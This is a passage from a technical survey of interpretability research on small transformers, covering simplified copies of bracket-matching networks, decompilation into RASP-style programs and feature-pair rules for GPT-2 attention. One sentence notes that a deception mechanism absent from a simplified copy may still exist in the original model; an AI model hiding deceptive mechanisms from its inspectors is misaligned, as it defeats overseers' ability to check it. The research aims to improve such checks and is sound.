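On seen structures, the simplified network needed only four of 32 directions to make almost the same predictions as the original. On unseen structures, it often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly perfect. Simplifying by clustering gave the same pattern. Someone who studied only the simplified networks would conclude that the original generalises worse than it does.

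The errors suggest that this is because the copies kept the distinction between odd and even depths but blurred the finer ones. On short strings with unseen structures, the copies generally attended too early, by an even number of positions. One of the strongest directions in the queries and keys encodes whether a depth is odd or even, which rules out half the positions because a pair of brackets always encloses an even number of others.

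At greater depths, when the original network made mistakes on the shallower brackets, it often attended to a depth two above or two below the right one, and a copy with eight directions did the same. But the copy also failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded. The directions came from strings no more than 10 deep, and the network may use other directions to tell deeper levels apart. Sampling deeper strings might help, although a feature that accounts for little of the variation could still be left out.

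Length complicates the comparison, because the strings with seen structures all have at most 30 brackets. Longer structures hardly ever recur by chance, since there are already 9.7 million possible structures for a string of 30 brackets. When Friedman and colleagues drew a fresh sample from the same source as the training data, almost every string had an unseen structure, and the results were nearly identical to those on their longer strings with unseen structures. So the copies diverge even on new data of the kind the network trained on, which a test set of short strings with familiar structures would have hidden.

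The model with one-hot attention agreed closely with the original soft-attention model on both seen and unseen structures. The two diverged only at greater depth, where the one-hot model was slightly more accurate. The improvement was largest at the deepest levels and in cases where the original gave the right bracket the most attention but still answered wrongly.

Softmax can produce such errors. If the correct bracket scores 4 points more than each of 20 other positions, it receives 73 per cent of the attention. If its lead shrinks to 2 points, it receives only 27 per cent, although it still ranks first. One-hot attention gives it 100 per cent in both cases. The network's queries and keys separated unfamiliar depths less clearly than familiar ones, so a shrinking lead is a likely explanation for the errors. Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, similarly trace some of transformers'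 failures on long inputs to softmax's inability to remove irrelevant positions. They substantially improved generalisation by removing those positions completely and changing how the network measures distance.

The one-hot copy is therefore closer to the algorithm a person would write, which makes it a worse guide to how far the network can be trusted on deep strings. The clustered copy errs in the opposite direction. Checking that the copies agree with the network on seen structures could not have revealed either problem, and checking agreement on unseen structures would still have missed the problem with one-hot attention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, gives a case where the direction of the error matters. If researchers find no mechanism for deception in a simplified copy of a model, the original may still have one, because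 the two can reach the same outputs differently.

A copy that closely agrees with a network can also lack what makes the network useful. In regression tasks, *Faithful to What?* (2025) found linear copies that closely approximated a network's outputs but predicted the data less well than the network did. Some copies did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### The same test on computer code

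Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks that predict the next character of a program. The networks had four layers with four heads each and were trained on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They projected the queries and keys of one head at a time onto fewer directions and counted how often the network's prediction stayed the same when it had originally been correct.

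Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. It did not differ clearly between the new Java functions and more deeply nested ones. In human-written code, the surrounding text gives clues about which bracket comes next, so an error in one head may matter less than it does in random strings of brackets.

The gap between languages was larger for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function than for spaces and Java keywords. Simplifying one head to 16 of 64 directions reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and to as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. The head appeared to be part of an induction head, like the one in the Transformer Program that looks up earlier letters. A symbolic rule ought to describe this mechanism better than most, but the head depended on details that the projection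 had removed.

Counting only correct predictions overstates how closely the copies match the original network, because agreement on closing brackets was lower when the original was wrong. Friedman and colleagues did not report results for one-hot attention on code, so it is unclear whether its good results on brackets would carry over. They also simplified only one component at a time, and thought replacing a whole circuit might cause larger divergences.

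### Solving the task without the expected pattern

One-hot attention worked on these networks because they already attended sharply to the right bracket. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a network can also match brackets with very different attention patterns. They call a method myopic if it examines one component, such as a head's attention pattern, in isolation.

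They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Take two strings that begin with `(` and `{` and continue with a thousand copies of `[]`. The thousand pairs should not affect the next closing bracket, which is `)` in one case and `}` in the other. Let **v** be what the rest of the string adds to the second head's output before normalisation, and **c** what each extra pair adds. After β pairs, layer normalisation gives

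$$\frac{\mathbf{v}+\beta\,\mathbf{c}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}+\beta\,\mathbf{c}\rVert}$$

If **c** is nonzero, this approaches the direction of **c** as β grows, and the information about the first bracket disappears. A network that is correct at every length must therefore make the contributions of each matched pair cancel. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They also proved an approximate version for training on strings of limited length, in which the permitted imbalance shrinks as the strings get longer.

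The condition applies to attention weights combined with values, so it leaves the weights a great deal of freedom. Even completely uniform attention can satisfy it. Suppose each combination of type and depth has its own direction, with a positive value for the opening bracket and an equal negative value for its partner. For the first five brackets of `([]{})`, the sum is

```
(1 + [2 − [2 + {2 − {2 = (1
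```

where the number after each bracket is its depth. Only the open bracket remains, and later components can read off the answer. Networks whose attention Wen and colleagues fixed to be uniform did learn the task, with over 99 per cent accuracy. Their attention weights contain no information about brackets, and taking the largest weight would make no sense because all the weights are equal.

Ordinary training did not favour the stack-like pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All reached at least 97 per cent accuracy, but most did not attend chiefly to the last open bracket. They measured the variation between two networks by summing the squared differences in their attention weights on the same string. Over 40 random starts, the average was 2.20 with position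 information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns.

Fixing the first layer to supply only type and depth lowered the average to 0.24. The proof covers exactly this kind of network, so random starts produced much less variety there than the theory allows. Changing the learning rate or how the first layer encoded depth did produce different patterns, most of them unlike a stack.

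Ebrahimi and colleagues saw a similar case in 2020. They checked whether any attention head gave its largest weight to the correct bracket for every closing bracket in a string. Without a start marker, their network for two types of bracket almost never passed this check, even at lengths where its accuracy was nearly perfect.

A readable attention pattern can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy its input, and its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets. This pattern is irrelevant to copying, because the network can pass each token along its residual stream without using attention.

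Balance was a better guide to performance. Networks that violated the balance condition more tended to be less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Penalising networks during training for changing their prediction when an irrelevant balanced block comes first reduced the violations and improved accuracy. Huang and colleagues, who recovered a RASP program from a network for a small Dyck language, likewise note that unbalanced attention may eventually fail as inputs get longer.

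### Later work on which mechanism the network uses

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found the same sharp pattern in networks like those of Friedman and colleagues. The second-layer head gave the relevant opening bracket at least 98 per cent of its attention. The networks rely on that connection, since blocking it lowered accuracy on distant brackets by about 97 percentage points on a harder set of languages, while blocking a random connection lowered it by only 1.4.

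When Sharma and colleagues removed directions associated with nesting from the queries and keys, attention to the right bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. This fits the two-step algorithm, in which the network computes depth first. Removing information about depth from the network's state had almost no effect, but they seem to have removed it from the final layer's state, after the head had already used it. An intervention in the wrong place can therefore make a necessary quantity look irrelevant.

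Sharma and colleagues' networks may have differed from those of Wen and colleagues partly because their task was larger. The uniform-attention solution above uses a separate direction for every combination of type and depth. Wen and colleagues' two types and four depths need 8 directions, which fit easily into their 50-entry vectors. Sharma and colleagues' twenty types and ten depths need 200, but their vectors had only 16 to 64 entries. Networks can fit overlapping directions into fewer entries, so this is only a possible explanation. Even on this larger task, one additional network reached comparable accuracy with a different solution, using its first layer to find the bracket.

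Different networks can thus solve one task in different ways, and a single network can have several explanations that pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. It found that several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour and that several algorithms passed tests of causal agreement with the network.

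Attention patterns may still help predict what a network will do on new inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on tasks where several rules fit the training data equally well but give different answers elsewhere. They successfully predicted which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar inputs, using only its attention on familiar ones. But when they disabled parts of the networks, they found that a pattern that predicted a rule sometimes suppressed it.

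## Translating ordinary trained transformers into RASP programs

Huang and colleagues take a small transformer trained in the ordinary way and rewrite it as a program that keeps its softmax weights before cutting anything. The bracket experiments instead simplified a trained network first and then measured what the simplified copy had lost. The rewriting is exact apart from one assumption about layer normalisation. The full program can run to millions of lines, but cutting sometimes leaves only three.

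### From programs to networks and back

*Tracr* had solved the opposite problem in 2023, turning RASP programs into transformers. Its compiler works out every value that each variable in a program can take, turns each operation into a hand-built attention head or per-position network, and stacks these into layers. Every variable gets its own entries in the residual stream. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Of the 14 numbers the compiled network keeps at each position, 12 describe the input, one records whether the current token is an x, and one holds the running fraction. Because researchers know the program in advance, they can use such a network to test whether an interpretability method finds it.

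Compiled networks also provide examples for training a model to translate weights back into code. Baker (2023) made an early attempt at this in *Inverse Tracr*. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) compiled about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and trained a transformer to translate the weights into RASP. On 1,000 new programs, 73 per cent of its translations computed the same function as the original program, and 26 per cent were identical to the original.

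Success in decompiling compiled transformers is little evidence that the same method would work on ordinary trained ones. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that compiled weights are mostly zeros in an orderly arrangement, while trained weights are dense and unstructured. Their decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it could decompile.

### Short programs and longer inputs

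Researchers had some reason to expect short programs in ordinary networks too. Some transformers trained on short inputs also work on longer ones, which is called length generalisation. Others fail, and a larger model or more data often makes little difference. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer generalises to longer inputs exactly when a short program in a variant of RASP solves the task (recounted in Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*). A formal version from 2025 replaced the short-program condition with the condition that the task be expressible in C-RASP.

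The formal version has a guarantee only for an idealised learner. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a setting in which a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs converges on one algorithm. The guarantee doesn't specify how long the inputs must be. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of the program, even for programs with only two levels of counting. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) concludes that C-RASP is too broad for such bounds and works with fixed-precision transformers instead.

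Expressibility alone is also a poor predictor, because the size of the program matters. Transformers fail to generalise on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of a's. They still fail when strings are limited to 50 a's, even though C-RASP can then express the task. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to the amount of training data needed. Its bound on the number of training strings grows exponentially with the limit on a's. Checking that a string has more than *k* a's takes a much shorter program, since it only has to store the number *k*, and networks generalise much better on that task.

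This theory concerns which programs a transformer can represent or learn, but it doesn't show that any trained network contains such a program. Huang and colleagues set out to test whether trained networks do.

### One attention head as four selectors

A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position they hold a vector with a single 1, which marks the token or the position. The transformer multiplies the token vector **t** by a matrix **E** and the position vector **p** by a matrix **P**, and adds the results. In the first layer, the score that position *i* gives to position *j* (with the scaling factor absorbed into the matrices) is therefore

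$$(\mathbf{E}\mathbf{t}_i+\mathbf{P}\mathbf{p}_i)^{\top}\,\mathbf{Q}^{\top}\mathbf{K}\,(\mathbf{E}\mathbf{t}_j+\mathbf{P}\mathbf{p}_j)$$

where **Q** and **K** are the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

$$\mathbf{t}_i^{\top}(\mathbf{E}^{\top}\mathbf{Q}^{\top}\mathbf{K}\mathbf{E})\,\mathbf{t}_j+\mathbf{t}_i^{\top}(\mathbf{E}^{\top}\mathbf{Q}^{\top}\mathbf{K}\mathbf{P})\,\mathbf{p}_j+\mathbf{p}_i^{\top}(\mathbf{P}^{\top}\mathbf{Q}^{\top}\mathbf{K}\mathbf{E})\,\mathbf{t}_j+\mathbf{p}_i^{\top}(\mathbf{P}^{\top}\mathbf{Q}^{\top}\mathbf{K}\mathbf{P})\,\mathbf{p}_j$$

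Each bracket now contains a fixed table of numbers. The first table has a row and a column for every token, so a reader can look up how strongly an "a" attends to a "b" wherever they stand. The last does the same for positions, and the middle two combine tokens with positions. In D-RASP each table becomes a selector:

```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos)
s3 = select(q=pos, k=token)
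s4 = select(q=pos, k=pos)
a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)
a2 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)
```

If the four tables give 1.2, 0.1, −0.3 and 2.0 for a pair of positions, they sum to 3.0, the same score as in the network. The `aggregate` operation applies softmax to these sums and takes a weighted average. If the weights are 0.5 on one "a", 0.3 on a "b" and 0.2 on another "a", `a1` holds 0.7 for "a" and 0.3 for "b", which is an unrounded weighted histogram of the tokens. A fixed matrix turns `a1` and `a2` back into the head's actual output.

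The per-position network becomes an `element_wise_op` that takes all the variables defined so far as input. A `project` operation converts each variable into scores for the possible next tokens, and the program adds up these scores. The program for a network with one layer and one head is 13 lines long.

Layer normalisation prevents the contributions to a vector from being separated, because it divides the vector by its standard deviation, which depends on all of them together. Huang and colleagues assume that replacing this varying divisor with a constant has a negligible effect on the network's outputs. They prove that if the replacement has no effect at all, the D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the network. They take encouragement from earlier work in which language models lost little performance after fine-tuning to do without the varying divisor, but the assumption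 can still fail for a particular network.

The translated program grows exponentially with the network's depth, because every head can read any earlier variable and output it as a new one, and heads in the next layer compare all pairs of variables. In a network with four heads per layer, where each variable has its own per-position function, the number of variables rises tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head in the fourth layer needs a selector for every pairing of 2,000 query variables with 2,000 key variables, which makes 16 million selectors for the four heads. The full program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a network with one such layer.

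In principle, D-RASP can do more than C-RASP because its variables hold real numbers instead of counts and true-or-false values. Huang and colleagues prove that the two define the same functions if the D-RASP program does not use `pos`, rounds its results to a fixed number of bits, and only has table entries for which *e* to the power of the entry is a fraction or zero. Comparing a weighted average with a threshold is then equivalent to comparing counts. For example, the average of a variable that marks a's exceeds one half exactly when more than half of the tokens are a's.

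### Cutting the program down

To avoid writing out the program's millions of lines, the method first prunes connections between whole heads and per-position networks, each of which stands for many lines. It then splits the surviving connections into separate paths, prunes those, and finally prunes individual selectors.

Each connection has a trainable gate that, when closed, replaces the information passing through it with a learned constant, or with zero in the case of selectors. Training penalises both the number of open gates and any difference between the pruned network's output probabilities and the original's. Changing the balance between the two penalties produces programs ranging from long and accurate to short and less accurate. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if at least one program reaches 90 per cent match accuracy, and keep the shortest that does.

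They then try to name the remaining parts. Where possible, they split each per-position function into functions of a single variable and test whether a simple primitive can replace each one, such as leaving the variable unchanged or keeping only its largest entry. Primitives for the tables in the selectors include `k==q`, which matches equal values; `k==q-1`, which matches the previous position; and a table of zeros, which gives every position the same score.

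The matching entries in these named tables are multiplied by 10,000, so softmax gives practically all the weight to the matching positions, which makes the soft attention almost hard. If no primitive fits, the method pushes the table's entries towards zero and whole numbers, and a person has to read the result as a heatmap. This happens often. In the programs that Huang and colleagues print, primitives replaced only 34 per cent of the selectors, 30 per cent of the output projections and 19 per cent of the per-position functions.

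### The most frequent character

In this task, the network reads a string of letters and a separator, and has to output the letter that occurred most often. The extracted program, leaving out a setting for special tokens, is

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty list in the first line means no selector remains, so every position gets equal weight and `a1` is a plain histogram. For "banana" with its start marker and separator, `a1` holds 3/8 for "a", 2/8 for "n", and 1/8 each for "b", the start marker and the separator. The second line uses each letter's share as its score and ignores the markers, so "a" scores highest.

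The one-layer network's 56 lines and the four-layer network's 16,201,616 lines both reduced to these three, with match accuracies of 99 and 100 per cent. The deeper network's predictions on this task hardly depended on its extra machinery.

Huang and colleagues also trained ten one-layer networks from different random starts. Pruning left seven different sets of connections, but all ten networks gave the same program. A program doesn't specify which head performs each operation, so it can reveal a similarity that a diagram of the network's components would not show.

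### Copying without repeats

Here the input is a list of distinct numbers, and the network has to write the list out again after the separator. Without the handling of special tokens, the core of the program is

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
```

This is the induction head that Friedman and colleagues found in a Transformer Program. The first two lines store each preceding token, and the next two use it to find what followed the current token earlier on. For the list 14, 23, 6, 9, the program runs as follows after the separator:

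| Current token | Position it attends to | Output |
|---|---|---|
| separator | the first number (by a special rule) | 14 |
| 14 | 23, which came after 14 | 23 |
| 23 | 6, which came after 23 | 6 |
| 6 | 9, which came after 6 | 9 |
| 9 | the separator, which came after 9 | end marker |

In the last row, a constant bias towards the end marker determines the output, because no number competes with it. This time the method extracted the induction head from a network with ordinary soft attention and named every operation automatically.

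The program depends on each number occurring only once. If 14 appeared twice, two positions would match and `a2` would blend their tokens. For lists in which single tokens can repeat but pairs cannot, the networks learned to match on two tokens. One such network changed its method during training, though its accuracy hardly changed. An earlier snapshot added up two separate matches, one for each token of the pair. Later the network combined three neighbouring tokens into a single variable and matched on that.

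### Brackets nested four deep

The program for one type of bracket with a maximum depth of four also starts from a plain histogram, much like the averaging head in Yao and colleagues' construction. A per-position function then determines which symbols may come next. It allows an opening bracket if the opening brackets outnumber the closing ones by less than four times the number of start markers, a closing bracket if more brackets have opened than closed, and the end of the string if the two numbers are equal. There is always exactly one start marker, so the first condition tests whether the depth is below four. Every share in the histogram has the same denominator, so the function can compare them without using the length of the string.

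For the same language, Yang and colleagues give a C-RASP program that also checks that the depth stayed between zero and four at every earlier position. The extracted program cannot check this. The strings `()` and `)(` produce the same histogram, so the program allows the same symbols after both, although no valid string begins with a closing bracket. Huang and colleagues trained and tested these networks only on valid strings, because the networks learned shortcuts when the data included invalid ones. Their match accuracy therefore does not measure what the network does after `)(`.

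### Which networks yielded programs

The networks had one, two or four layers and learned from inputs of up to 50 tokens. Huang and colleagues then tested them on lengths of 51 to 150, and compared programs with networks on random inputs of up to 150. They treated a network as generalising if it got at least 90 per cent of the inputs in the longest range, 101 to 150, completely right. For each task they tried many settings and kept the network that generalised best:

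| Type of task | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three failures on algorithmic tasks were parity, binary addition and copying with repeats. Three of the nine successes on formal languages provide no evidence about attention, because their programs don't use it. In the language of alternating 1s and 0s, for example, the current symbol determines what can follow.

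The division looks less clean across random starts. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with identical settings for each algorithmic task on which some network had generalised:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| More frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 |
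| Reversing, no repeated token | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| More frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At least three of these networks yielded a program but did not generalise, and at least three others generalised but did not yield a program. Some of these may be borderline, since a network with 89 per cent accuracy on the longest inputs counts as not generalising. Even so, generalisation and decompilation are less closely correlated than the results for the selected networks suggest.

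### Where the program and the network part

Because the exact rewriting comes before any cutting, any disagreement between the final program and the network must come from a later step. Huang and colleagues report the average match accuracy of the decompiled networks after each one:

| Step | Average match accuracy |
|---|---|
| Constant layer normalisation and first pruning | 93% |
| Splitting per-position functions and pruning paths | 93% |
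| Pruning selectors | 95% |
| Replacing parts with primitives | 95% |

Nearly all of the loss occurs in the first step. That step both prunes the model and replaces the varying divisor with a constant, so these figures don't show how much of the loss comes from each change. Making attention almost hard in the last step causes no loss on average.

Match accuracy rose or fell much more for some programs than it did on average. The last step lowered it from 92 to 80 per cent for one network that handled three interleaved strings, and from 94 to 86 per cent for one that counted upwards. Both programs fell below the threshold for success, which Huang and colleagues apply after pruning. Other networks for the same two tasks gave programs that stayed above 90 per cent. For brackets nested up to 12 deep, the same step raised match accuracy from 92 to 99 per cent.

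It also raised that program's accuracy on the task from 92 to 100 per cent. One-hot attention had a similar effect on deeply nested brackets, where the simplified copy did better than the network. The copy's training may also have contributed. When Huang and colleagues simplify tables that no primitive fits, they train them on the original task and check that match accuracy does not fall too far. This training rewards correct answers whether or not the network gives them.

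### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures on networks that did not generalise to the networks themselves, which probably rely on tangled heuristics instead of a short program. They have some direct evidence for this. When they kept the original layer normalisation and only pruned connections, most of the networks that had failed still needed many of their connections to reach 90 per cent.

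However, every failure in their main results occurred at the step that makes layer normalisation's divisor constant. A network could use the varying divisor in its algorithm, for example to enlarge differences that shrink as the input gets longer. Its program might be short in a language that included this operation, but D-RASP, as the method uses it, lacks it.

The method also failed to decompile five networks that generalised on formal languages. One had learned brackets nested up to three deep and was right on every test string. The method found programs for depths of 2, 4 and 12, and the depth-4 program would solve the depth-3 task if its four were changed to a three. The network may have solved the task another way, but the failure to decompile it doesn't mean that it failed to generalise. Another of the five had learned a language that C-RASP cannot express. Huang and colleagues take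 that failure as agreeing with the theory and suspect that their test strings were too easy to expose the network's weakness. Failures are weak evidence for the theory if they can count in its favour whether or not the network generalised.

The test is also harder to pass for a network that makes mistakes, because the program has to reproduce those mistakes rather than just solve the task. Huang and colleagues tested how much this matters on six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but mostly failed completely on the longest inputs. When they required agreement only up to length 50, three could be decompiled. Erratic behaviour on long inputs had apparently prevented this before, not the lack of a simple method for short ones. The other three still could not be decompiled, which makes them the better evidence for tangled heuristics.

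A more decisive test would use networks known to contain a short program that fails on long inputs. One could write such a program, train a transformer to imitate it, including its mistakes, and check whether the method recovers it. If it did, a failure on another network would be much stronger evidence that the network contains no such program. *Tracr* can build networks from known programs, but these networks have no layer normalisation, so they would not test the step where the failures occurred.

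### What 90 per cent agreement leaves open

A 90 per cent match threshold is stricter for some tasks than for others. A program that copies a list of 50 numbers has to match the network on all of them, so one that agrees on 99.8 per cent of individual numbers matches on only about 90 per cent of lists. When the answer is a single bit, a program can meet the threshold while giving a different answer from the network on one input in ten, and guessing would already agree about half the time.

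A program can also agree with a network without describing how it works, as Weiss and colleagues' sorting networks showed. If the threshold is 90 per cent agreement and the network answers 95 per cent of inputs correctly, any correct program will pass, even though it shares none of the network's mistakes.

The stronger evidence is that Huang and colleagues derive their programs from the network's weights and check by intervention that the remaining parts are enough to produce its answers. But the network may also use parts that were removed. If two heads do the same job, the gates can remove one of them, and the program will show only one mechanism where the network has two.

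The reported figures are also sometimes inconsistent. For copying without repeats, the network is right on more than 99 per cent of inputs and the final program on practically all of them, so match accuracy should be at least 99 per cent. The reported value is 94 per cent, which means at least one of these figures must have been measured differently.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, show that networks whose outputs agree can use different methods. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first and two rely on counting. From each program they made 100 networks with different weights and shapes, and all 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate. Comparing the networks' internal states distinguished sorting from counting. On a scale where 1 means that two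 programs' networks cannot be told apart, pairs of different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of one sorting and one counting program scored 0.01.

Testing a sample cannot show that outputs agree on inputs of every length. A proof could, but no algorithm can settle the question for all C-RASP programs. Yang and colleagues proved that it is undecidable whether a C-RASP program accepts any string at all, which implies that it is also undecidable whether two programs accept the same strings. They also describe a restricted form of C-RASP, equivalent to transformers with fixed precision, for which an algorithm exists. Even for this form, the shortest string on which two programs differ can be exponentially long in the size of the programs, far beyond the 150 tokens of these tests.

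## Token-pattern rules for attention features in GPT-2

Huang and colleagues could rewrite their networks as programs because they knew which variables to start from, the token and its position. In a language model, these two variables soon become insufficient. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. By the middle layers, the vector at each word combines the word with its grammar, the topic and whatever earlier heads have copied there. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the vectors into learned parts, called features, and looks for rules that connect them. In one of its illustrations, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.

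They describe three kinds of rule but measure the accuracy of only the simplest kind. The simplest rules predict features in the early layers fairly well, though the test was lenient in several ways.

### Splitting a vector into features

Each vector in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, so at most 768 directions can be at right angles to each other. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) explains that a language model represents more features than it has such directions, so the features have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap does little harm if only a few features matter at any one word, but it makes the individual entries of the vector hard to interpret.

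Whole heads are hard to interpret too. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90 per cent perform several unrelated tasks.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break such vectors into features. The one Friedman and colleagues used for the input to attention has 24,576 features, each with its own direction. For every vector, it gives each feature an activation of zero or more, then rebuilds the vector by multiplying each direction by its activation and adding the results. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the use of many features at once. The vector for "Toronto" might be rebuilt as 9 times a "Canadian city" direction plus 4 times a "place in a list" direction, with almost every other feature at zero.

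The rebuilt vector is approximate. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer in GPT-2 small with its rebuilt version, the model kept 76 to 99 per cent of the benefit the layer brings to its predictions. Friedman and colleagues do not analyse the remaining error.

The features also come without names. Researchers usually name one by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, which takes judgement. For example, passages about Canadians and their languages could suggest "cities", "Canada" or "languages". The strongest-activating passages also can't show what switches a feature off, because it is on in all of them. Friedman and colleagues wanted rules that would cover both what switches a feature on and what switches it off.

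### An output feature as a sum over pairs

They used one sparse autoencoder for the vectors entering a head and another for the head's output. Take one output feature, with direction **u**. Its activation at position *t* is

$$\max\Big(0,\;\sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\sum_k f_k(i)\,V(k)\Big),\qquad V(k)=\mathbf{d}_k^{\top}\mathbf{W}_V^{\top}\mathbf{u}$$

where *a*<sub>t,i</sub> is the attention from position *t* to position *i*, *f*<sub>k</sub>(*i*) is the activation of input feature *k* at position *i*, **d**<sub>k</sub> is that feature's direction, and **W**<sub>V</sub> is the head's value matrix. *V*(*k*) is the value score. If it is positive, attending to feature *k* raises the output feature, and if it is negative, attending to *k* lowers it.

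The attention weights depend on features as well. Before softmax, the score that position *t* gives to position *i* is

$$\sum_{q,k} f_q(t)\,f_k(i)\,A(q,k),\qquad A(q,k)=\mathbf{d}_q^{\top}\mathbf{W}_Q^{\top}\mathbf{W}_K\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

*A*(*q*, *k*) is the attention score for a pair of features, with *q* at the current position and *k* at the earlier one. It comes from expanding the query-key product, as the selectors in D-RASP did, but with learned features in place of tokens and positions. The full table of these scores for one head would have about 604 million entries.

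An example with invented numbers shows how the three kinds of rule arise. The current word is "speak", and the output feature promotes "English". Most Canadian cities get a score of 3 before softmax and contribute +1 when the head attends to them. Montreal, where French dominates, gets a score of 4 and contributes −1. Ten other words each get a score of 0 and contribute nothing.

| Cities earlier in the text | Attention on Montreal | Attention on other cities | Sum | Output |
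|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Toronto, Montreal | 0.64 | 0.24 | −0.41 | 0 |
| Toronto, Vancouver, Montreal | 0.52 | 0.38 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Toronto, Vancouver, Calgary, Montreal | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first row is a skip-gram rule, `[Canadian city] ... [speak] → English`, where the dots stand for any words in between. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) had described such patterns for single tokens.

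The second row is an absence rule, `[Montreal] ... [speak] ↛ English`. Montreal is a distractor that suppresses the "English" output in two ways. It contributes −1 directly, and it takes attention away from Toronto. Even if Montreal contributed 0, the lost attention alone would reduce the output from 0.67 to 0.24.

The last two rows show a counting rule, which weighs two patterns against each other. In Friedman and colleagues' illustration, "English" wins if the promoting pattern occurs more often than the suppressing one. In the example, however, it takes three other cities to outweigh one occurrence of Montreal, because softmax gives Montreal 2.7 times as much attention as each of them. A rule that lists the two patterns without this ratio is therefore incomplete.

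In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already split attention scores into pairs of features in GPT-2 small, and found a mechanism much like a counting rule. One feature is active inside square brackets and grows stronger with deeper nesting. Opening brackets raise it and closing brackets lower it, mostly through one attention head. But this head attends to brackets whatever the current token is, mainly because of a constant bias term, so the rule needs no query feature. Friedman and colleagues' formula omits such bias terms.

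### Choosing which pairs to keep

To avoid searching every pair, Friedman and colleagues first take the 100 input features with the highest value scores for a given output feature. For each of these keys, they then take the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. This leaves 10,000 pairs, which they rank in one of two ways.

The first ranking multiplies the pair's attention score by its value score, so it uses only the network's weights. Weights can be informative about attention. In larger models from the Gemma and Llama families, Liu and Deng used weights to pick out features that should direct attention to a few targets. Removing these features changed that attention by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing comparable features.

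A pair can have large weights but rarely occur in text. One output feature in GPT-2's first layer responds to passages about cars. Its highest-scoring pairs by weight combine "vehicle", "vehicles" or "truck" with "sober", but "sober" appears in none of the three passages that activate the feature most. Another feature's list includes what seem to be features for positions 69 and 81, although the test passages were only 64 tokens long.

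The second ranking uses a sample of text. It multiplies each pair's attention score by 1 and calculates how much the output feature would change if that multiplier changed slightly. Pairs that never occur in the sample get an importance of zero.

The final rule is a list of the best pairs joined by "or". It predicts that the output feature is active if any pair on the list matches, which means that its query feature is active at the current position and its key feature is active there or anywhere earlier. For one first-layer feature, a single pair explains most of what it does:

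```
...[If] ... [then]
```

It is active on "then" in sentences such as "If that's his attitude, then". The car feature needs a longer list, but each entry is easy to read.

Distractors cannot appear on these lists, because the method starts from the features with the highest value scores. The accuracy results therefore apply only to skip-gram rules.

### How often the rules are right

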